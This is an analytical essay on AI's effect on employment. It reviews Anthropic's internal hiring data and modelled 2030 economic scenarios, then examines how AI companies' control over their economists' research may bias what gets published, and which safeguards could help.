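For their October 2026 study of Anthropic's workforce, Wilmers and colleagues had access to employment records, logs of AI use, calendars, internal messages and managers' scorecards on applicants, none of which an outsider would get. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that since early 2025 the junior share of technical hires has fallen from 27 to 9 per cent, and the junior share of technical staff from 21 to 14 per cent.

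These figures are percentages, and the company tripled in size in a year, according to Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*. If its technical staff also tripled, a fall from 21 to 14 per cent would mean twice as many junior employees as before. If technical hiring tripled, a fall from 27 to 9 per cent would mean the same number of junior hires. A fast-growing company may also want experienced people for reasons unrelated to AI.

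The better evidence that AI played a part comes from managers. Wallstreetcn reports that in an internal survey in April 2026, about a third of machine learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they had reduced hiring because of AI. The researchers also followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. But some output measures are crude. Engineers now submit five times as many code changes as they did six months earlier, which doesn't mean the company gets five times as much useful software.

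Wilmers and colleagues suggest that Anthropic could be a leading indicator for the wider economy. That is plausible for software firms that can afford to use AI without much restraint. Anthropic is a much weaker guide to hospitals and trucking companies, which can't hand most of their work to software agents.

### Three versions of 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses a model of the US economy to calculate output, wages and unemployment in 2030 from assumptions about AI. The evidence discussed so far covers only the present or recent past.

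It starts with tasks. In the middle scenario, called "substantial", AI can affect 30 per cent of the work people do, weighted by pay. Employers use it for 40 per cent of that, so AI is involved in 12 per cent of all work. On that work it raises productivity by 57 per cent, or 0.45 in logarithms. Since wages make up 60 per cent of the economy's costs, the gain in overall productivity is roughly

0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032

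or about 3 per cent. Yet GDP ends up 8.3 per cent higher than it would be without AI. Most of the difference comes from investment. When a machine takes over a task, someone has to buy the machine, and in this scenario the economy has 14 per cent more capital by 2030, including computers and data centres.

The next step is to calculate displacement. In the model, AI does three-quarters of its work alone, and one new task appears for people for every four it takes over. The net loss is 0.12 × 0.75 × 0.75, or nearly 7 per cent of the work people used to do. All of it comes from knowledge work, defined in the model as management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ 62 per cent of workers.

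Some knowledge workers then have to find other kinds of work. The claims clerk might look for a job in a warehouse or a care home, where employers are hiring, but her experience counts for little there. The model assumes that in normal times, searching outside one's own group of occupations is 17 per cent as effective as searching within it. The substantial scenario lowers this to 8 per cent and the extreme scenario to 4 per cent. Pay for knowledge work also adjusts slowly, so employers cut jobs instead of just cutting wages. Unemployment rises whenever knowledge work loses workers faster than the other occupations hire them.

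| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | | |
| Work that AI can affect | – | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | – | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where AI is used | – | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work done without a person | – | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks for people per task automated | – | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
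| **Results in 2030** | | | | |
| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Knowledge workers' wages compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other workers' wages compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Knowledge jobs since mid-2026 | – | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
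| Unemployment, knowledge workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, the economy is a third larger, but workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI. Nearly all the extra income goes to the owners of capital.

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios and say that they are not predictions, so the middle one, the substantial scenario, is not presented as the most likely. It is, however, close to what the public expects. The economists surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026 and put the median answers into the model, which gave results near that scenario. Opinions varied widely. About 30 per cent of respondents expected AI to save no time on tasks suited to it, while 49 per cent expected it to cut the time by at least half.

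Some of the starting values come from Anthropic's other research. For example, the share of work that AI could affect in mid-2026, 14 per cent, is the average observed exposure. The modellers chose a more cautious starting productivity gain per task, about a quarter of the one behind Anthropic's earlier estimate of 1.8 points of extra growth, because they relied on field trials and leading firms instead of Claude's guesses about time saved.

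The results also depend on how quickly investors supply capital. The economists assumed a faster response than past saving would suggest, reasoning that investors around the world finance data centres and builders finish them within a year or two. If capital were scarce enough, the average wage would fall instead of rising.

The model leaves out recessions, government policy, financial crises and advances in robotics. It also leaves out the further job losses that can follow when unemployed people spend less, which could make the extreme scenario considerably worse. Nor does it include the lasting loss of pay that people often suffer after changing occupation, because it assumes that anyone who finds work in the other group immediately earns the full wage there. The division into two groups is very coarse. The technical paper counts registered nurses as knowledge workers, yet Anthropic's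 *What will our economic future look like?*, the interactive version, lists nursing as a job that displaced knowledge workers might move into.

Eighteen outside economists, including Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Emi Nakamura, commented on a draft, though Anthropic did not ask them to endorse the conclusions. Several pointed out that AI might raise the returns to capital and that wages in exposed and unexposed occupations might diverge, so the model now includes both effects. Other objections remain unresolved. Some reviewers doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all. Some thought the extreme scenario was better seen as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what is already visible. More than one argued that the model may underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. In the model, AI can increase research, but the new ideas don't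 improve AI itself, so even in the extreme scenario the extra research adds less than 1 per cent to labour productivity by 2030.

### Where the methods agree

The household survey, payroll records and interviews show little sign of mass layoffs. Companies have announced layoffs and blamed AI, but SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that some of these cuts seem to have more to do with freeing up cash for AI investment or reversing over-hiring during the pandemic. There is more evidence of reduced hiring, particularly of young and junior staff. Because it comes from people with different data and employers, the combined evidence is more convincing than any one study. However, Anthropic produced most of the studies, and its customers and staff are unusually heavy users of AI.

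These figures measure different things, so they can't be combined, and none of them can be converted into a number of jobs lost across the economy. Massenkoff and McCrory's 14 per cent is a fall in the rate at which young people start jobs, while the Stanford economists' 19 per cent is a gap in how many hold them. The two-thirds in the interviews is a share of companies, and it counts a company that hired one person fewer the same as one that hired a hundred fewer. Anthropic's fall from 27 to 9 per cent describes the mix of its new staff.

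The 2030 scenarios can't be checked against the hiring evidence either, because the model doesn't distinguish workers by age or seniority. It covers people who lose a job in one kind of work and search for another, while the clearest signs of trouble so far concern people who were never hired.

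## How far company-employed economists are independent

Much of the evidence on AI and jobs comes from economists whose employers sell the technology they study. Even if these economists do careful, honest work, the public can still get a distorted picture, because an employer influences research at several points and readers can detect few of these influences in the finished paper.

Suppose an economist at an AI company wants to know whether her employer's product has reduced the hiring of insurance clerks. Her manager may steer her towards a question about productivity instead. If she goes ahead, she will use company records that no outsider can check. The colleagues who comment on her drafts probably share the company's outlook, since it hired them partly for that. She may own shares whose price depends on how investors see AI. When she finishes, someone above her decides whether and when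 to publish the paper. The professor best placed to criticise it may be hoping for a grant from the same company.

A company that chooses which studies to publish can mislead readers even if every study is sound. Suppose it runs ten good studies of how AI changed junior hiring, each covering different firms. The estimated changes, in per cent, are −8, −6, −5, −4, −3, −1, 0, +1, +2 and +4, which average −2. If the company publishes only the five highest, the public average is +1.2, and AI seems to create junior jobs. If it publishes only the five lowest, the average is −5.2. A referee checking the published studies would find no errors in either case. Approving welcome results faster than awkward ones would have the same effect until the delayed studies came out.

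### The dispute at OpenAI

In December 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had become hesitant to publish research on AI's negative effects, citing four sources close to the situation (CleanTechnica, 2025). Tom Cunningham, a co-author of OpenAI's large study of ChatGPT use, had left the company in September. In a farewell message, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm" (eWeek, *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, 2025). At least one other member of his team left. Cunningham joined METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangers to the public (Gizmodo, *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*).

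Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded in an internal message: "My POV on hard subjects is not that we shouldn't talk about them." But he argued that because OpenAI puts AI into the world, it also has to "take agency for the outcomes". Kwon may have meant only that researchers should help solve the problems they find, but this approach could delay a paper on job losses until the company had an answer to the problem.

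OpenAI's spokesperson told WIRED that the company had expanded its economic research since hiring Chatterji. That may be true, but a team can publish more papers while holding back those that are awkward for the company. The complaint deserves some weight because several people made it, one of them in writing to his colleagues. Still, most of them are anonymous, and neither eWeek nor Gizmodo identifies a study that OpenAI stopped.

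Both outlets connect the dispute with Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in October 2024 after more than six years in policy research. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage wrote that so many people reviewed the company's output that he found it hard to publish on everything he cared about, and that the constraints had "become too much" for him. He thought some constraints were reasonable in industry, and he had helped write several versions of OpenAI's policies. His account shows that the review was burdensome, but not that it singled out bad news about jobs.

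Brundage said he also left because it is difficult to be impartial about an organisation while working closely with its people every day, a reason that applies to any company. OpenAI offered him funding, computing credits and early access to models for his independent work. Meyer (2024) reported in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* that he had not decided whether to accept, because he thought doing so might compromise his independence or the appearance of it.

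### Critics and replies

Brad Carson, a former university president, told Tiku that former academics had sent him policy papers that their new employers in the technology industry would not let them publish. He compared them to an Exxon employee who wants to write freely about climate change. Carson chairs a super PAC (a political group that can raise and spend unlimited sums) backed by Anthropic and employees of leading AI companies, so he is not simply hostile to the industry. He declined to name the companies that blocked the papers, which makes his claim impossible to check.

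Stephen Casper of Harvard's Kennedy School thinks the prospect of a job at an AI company influences people who have never worked for one. Speaking from his former office at MIT, he said most people on that floor had some idea of working at Anthropic in the future. A researcher who hopes to work there might avoid a critical topic without being asked to. This is one person's impression of a single floor, but the incentive is real and grows as the companies hire more academics.

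Molly Kinder, formerly of the Brookings Institution, expects the professors who joined Google and Anthropic in 2026 to push for the release of more data. But she worries that they may not be able to speak freely, which she thinks would be a loss because few people both understand the technology and have the public's trust.

The companies say their research serves the public. Jack Clark, who heads the Anthropic Institute, said it helps "produce better data for the world" even when the findings are bad news about AI. Google's spokesperson said decision makers need more research and data, and Chatterji emphasised the value of publishing quickly. These statements could all be true of a company that withholds some of its findings. Tiku notes that over the past decade, employees of social platforms such as Facebook and YouTube have alleged that their companies withheld research on harm to users.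 The companies would address this concern better by saying who can stop a paper from being published, and on what grounds.

### Who can stop a paper

Job postings are only weak evidence of how independent these economists are. OpenAI listed an economist job under Global Affairs in 2025 and one under Finance in 2026. In the 2025 posting, OpenAI described the team as helping to shape "the global conversation around AI and economic growth". According to Gizmodo, Chatterji reported to the head of Global Affairs, Chris Lehane, a former political operative known for damage control.

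The switch could mean that the economists now answer to someone else, or only that another department pays for the post. Neither label shows who approves papers, and an economist in Finance may still need permission from lawyers and communications staff. Finance also has its own interest in what the company says about AI, since OpenAI and Anthropic were both moving towards selling shares to the public by June 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

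In June 2026 OpenAI (2026) invited proposals from outside economists for its Economic Research Exchange, which offers a $25,000 grant, $7,500 a month for an assistant, and usage data under a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers design the study and analyse the data independently, but they must share interim findings with OpenAI's team and coordinate publication with the company to ensure accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context".

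The privacy check protects users, but a check for "appropriate context" could cover almost anything. Suppose an economist on the Exchange finds that firms using ChatGPT hired 10 per cent fewer graduates. OpenAI could ask her to add that the same firms raised pay for existing staff. The addition might improve the paper, but negotiating it could take months. The call for proposals sets no deadline for the review and doesn't specify who decides if the two sides disagree. OpenAI describes the terms as preliminary, so the signed contracts may be clearer. The three companies appear to have no similar public rule for the economists they employ.

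### Anthropic's money for outside research

When Anthropic launched its Economic Futures Program in June 2025, it offered researchers grants of $10,000 to $50,000 each, $5,000 in credits for using Claude, and advice on analysing the Economic Index (Anthropic, 2025). It asked them to present and share their findings within six months. In an interview reprinted by BusinessGhana (*As job losses loom, Anthropic launches program to track AI's economic fallout*), Anthropic's Sarah Heck said the work did not have to be peer-reviewed.

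A year later, Anthropic committed $200 million to a much larger research fund in its *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Only institutions can apply. In July the company said most grants would be between $5 million and $30 million, with none below $1 million. It said it had struggled to manage many small grants at once and thought large projects would have more impact.

At $5 million to $30 million each, $200 million pays for about 7 to 40 studies, whereas it would pay for 4,000 small ones at $50,000 each. Large trials can answer questions that small ones can't, such as whether a new form of unemployment insurance works across a whole state. But a research institute that has built a team around a $20 million grant will find it harder to offend the funder than a professor who received $20,000.

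The fund will test ideas from Anthropic's own policy proposals, including pilots of guaranteed jobs and accounts that give people a stake in AI-driven growth. Some could cost Anthropic money, such as taxes on computing power or on tokens, the small units of text that AI models process. Anthropic's willingness to pay to study them counts in its favour. However, all five of the fund's priorities concern how workplaces, workers and governments should adapt to AI. None covers whether companies should introduce AI more slowly, or what happens if a few of them dominate the market. OpenAI's Exchange does include the question of market dominance. Anthropic says it welcomes ambitious proposals outside its priorities.

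Anthropic wants grantees to share what they learn publicly at key milestones, which makes it harder to hide a disappointing result. But neither the fund's research agenda nor its main page, Anthropic's *Economic Futures*, says whether the company can review or delay a paper, or who controls the data, though the grant contracts may. In a separate $5 million programme on users' wellbeing, Anthropic promised that grantees would "work fully independently" and publish their work as open-source projects. The economics fund would be easier to trust if Anthropic made the same promise there.

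### Evidence from central banks and medicine

Central bank economists are the closest comparison to company economists who judge their employer's actions. After the 2008 financial crisis, several central banks bought large quantities of bonds to stimulate the economy, a policy called quantitative easing (QE), and their economists studied whether it had worked. *Fifty shades of QE* (Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues, 2021) compared 54 studies by central bankers and academics. The central bankers found larger effects on output and inflation. All of their papers reported a statistically significant effect on output, compared with half of the academic papers.

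Central bankers who reported larger effects of quantitative easing (QE) on output did better in their careers. An estimate one standard deviation higher was associated with a gain of about half a rank, such as moving halfway from economist to senior economist. In a survey of 24 central banks, 38 per cent said management always reviewed papers before release, and another 21 per cent said it often did. Researchers at Germany's Bundesbank, whose leaders were critical of QE, found smaller effects than academics did. This result is statistically weak, but it suggests that research may lean towards the employer's view, whatever that view is.

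Weale and Wieladek challenged the main result in *Fifty Shades of QE Revisited*, using methods that give less weight to extreme estimates. The gap in estimated effects shrank by more than half and could have been due to chance, although the central bankers still used more favourable language. Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues (2023) replied that the extreme estimates came from respected papers that central bankers had quoted in speeches. Their new analysis found a gap in the same direction from the lowest estimates to the highest, but it was mostly not statistically significant. The difference in tone is therefore well established, but the gap in estimated effects depends a good deal on a few papers that reported very large effects.

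The comparison with central bankers is imperfect. They have no equity stake in QE, and anyone can check their work against public output and inflation figures, whereas only Anthropic has Claude's raw records. But a professor on leave at an AI company depends less on the employer for promotion than a central bank economist does. Some of the central bank gap may also reflect who applies, since people who believe in a policy may prefer to work where they can use it. Anthropic openly makes a similar selection by advertising for economists who treat transformative AI as a live question.

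Medicine has more data on sponsors. *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* (Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues, 2025) reviews medical evidence and reports that industry-sponsored studies were on average 1.4 times more likely to report significant results that favoured the sponsor. The gap was much smaller in randomised trials. In observational studies, the odds of a significant result were 22.4 times higher with a sponsor. If half of the independent studies found a significant result, about 96 per cent of the sponsored studies would have found one at those odds.

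Economists may not follow the same pattern as drug researchers, but the reason for the difference probably applies to them too. Researchers have more freedom in an observational study than in a randomised trial to choose whom to compare and what to adjust for. Studies of usage data and hiring are mostly observational, while many of the projects that Anthropic wants to support through its fund are randomised trials.

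### Trust and disclosure

Barrios and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they asked economists and members of the US public how much they believed the findings of various journal articles, then revealed a conflict of interest and asked how it changed their view. Trust fell by 28 per cent on average. It fell by 20 per cent if the data were private, and by 52 per cent if the company that supplied the data kept a right to review the results. When the company gave up that right, trust rose by 12 per cent.

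The size of the payment mattered less. Trust fell by 37 per cent when the author had received a $10,000 consulting fee and by 44 per cent when the fee was $1 million. Barrios and colleagues think this fits a worry about motivated reasoning better than a worry that researchers sell their results. In motivated reasoning, people judge evidence more favourably when it supports a conclusion they want to be true.

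The experiment measured how much respondents trusted articles in reputable peer-reviewed journals, not whether the articles were biased. A report on a company's own website has usually had less outside checking, so readers may discount it more. The result on review rights applies most directly, because OpenAI's Exchange combines private data with company review, much like the arrangement respondents trusted least.

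Economics journals rely mainly on disclosure. The American Economic Association's *Disclosure Policy* requires authors who submit to its journals to name any interested party that has given them at least $10,000 in support in the past three years. Access to data counts as support, and authors must say whether anyone had the right to review the paper before it circulated. An economist on OpenAI's Exchange would have to declare the grant, the data and any such right. The association also publishes papers only if other people can get access to the data and code, which is difficult for research on private conversations.

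The association urges economists to follow its disclosure principles elsewhere, including in newspaper articles and testimony to legislators, but it can't enforce them on company reports. Those reports already name the employer, so readers would benefit more from knowing who approved the text and whether the authors own shares. Even full disclosure can't reveal missing studies. In the example of the ten hiring studies, readers would still see an average of +1.2 if five of the studies came with perfect disclosure statements and the rest were missing.

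### Alarm can also serve a company

Companies publish some findings that look unwelcome. Anthropic has reported that junior staff make up a shrinking share of its own technical hires, and it tells visitors to its interactive model that very fast growth would harm knowledge workers' wages and job prospects. These examples are evidence that company economists don't publish only good news, but they are weaker evidence of independence, because a company may benefit from alarm about AI.

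Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has repeatedly warned that AI could automate much white-collar work. David Sacks, then the White House's special adviser on AI, accused the company of "fear-mongering" as part of a strategy of regulatory capture, or getting rules written in its own favour. Sacks also had a position to defend, since he was speaking for an administration that promotes AI's benefits. But alarm could help Anthropic even without new rules, because investors presented with a scenario in which AI eliminates a fifth of knowledge jobs might conclude that the product could be worth a great deal.

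On that view, Anthropic's least convenient finding was that unemployment among exposed workers had hardly changed, which fits poorly with Amodei's warnings. Anthropic published it anyway, but it could also reassure customers and politicians who fear job losses. Almost any result helps a company with some audience, so readers can't decide which findings to doubt by asking who benefits.

Comparing companies whose public positions differ is more useful. If critics accuse OpenAI of playing down harm and Anthropic of exaggerating it, a result that both report is harder to blame on either company's bias. This comparison doesn't reveal blind spots that the companies share. Mishkin told Tiku that AI companies sometimes focus on a future "where every worker gets automated one day" and look less closely at worse jobs, or at employers who use AI as permission to restructure. Companies usually decide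 internally what to study. The Anthropic Institute, for example, developed its research questions with staff and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, though Anthropic invites outside feedback on them.

### Safeguards

No single reform would deal with all these influences.

| Safeguard | What it would fix | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| A public register of studies, with each entry made before anyone sees the results | Selective publication, because readers could see which studies never appeared | Questions that nobody chose to study |
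| A right to publish after a fixed period, such as 30 days, with changes only for privacy, legal reasons or factual errors | Vague or endless company review | Researchers who censor themselves |
| Secure access to the underlying records for outside teams | Results that only the company can check | The company's choice of what to record |
| A statement in each report of who reviewed it, who could have stopped it and whether the authors own shares | Readers' uncertainty about conflicts of interest | The conflicts themselves |
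| An independent body that chooses grantees and holds the money | Grantees' fear of offending the company | The company's power to stop giving |
| Outside critics whom the company doesn't choose, with their comments published in full | A shared outlook among the staff | The authors' freedom to ignore the comments |

The register would do the most to reduce selective publication. In the example, readers would know that five of the ten studies were missing and could ask why. The register would work well for planned trials but less well for studies of usage data, because an economist can look at the data before registering a question. Outside access matters more for those studies. The totals that Anthropic already publishes provide some of that access, but outsiders can't use them to relabel the original conversations.

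A right to publish would be simple to write into a contract, and the survey suggests it would make company research more believable. An independent grant-making body might attract researchers who would refuse direct funding. Casper, who has vowed never to work for a large technology company, told Tiku he would be open to AI companies' money if it came through a third party. Anthropic has already tried a limited form of outside criticism by inviting economists of its own choosing to comment on its 2030 scenarios. Banning staff from owning shares would probably achieve less than any of these measures, since an economist without shares still has a manager and a career to think about.
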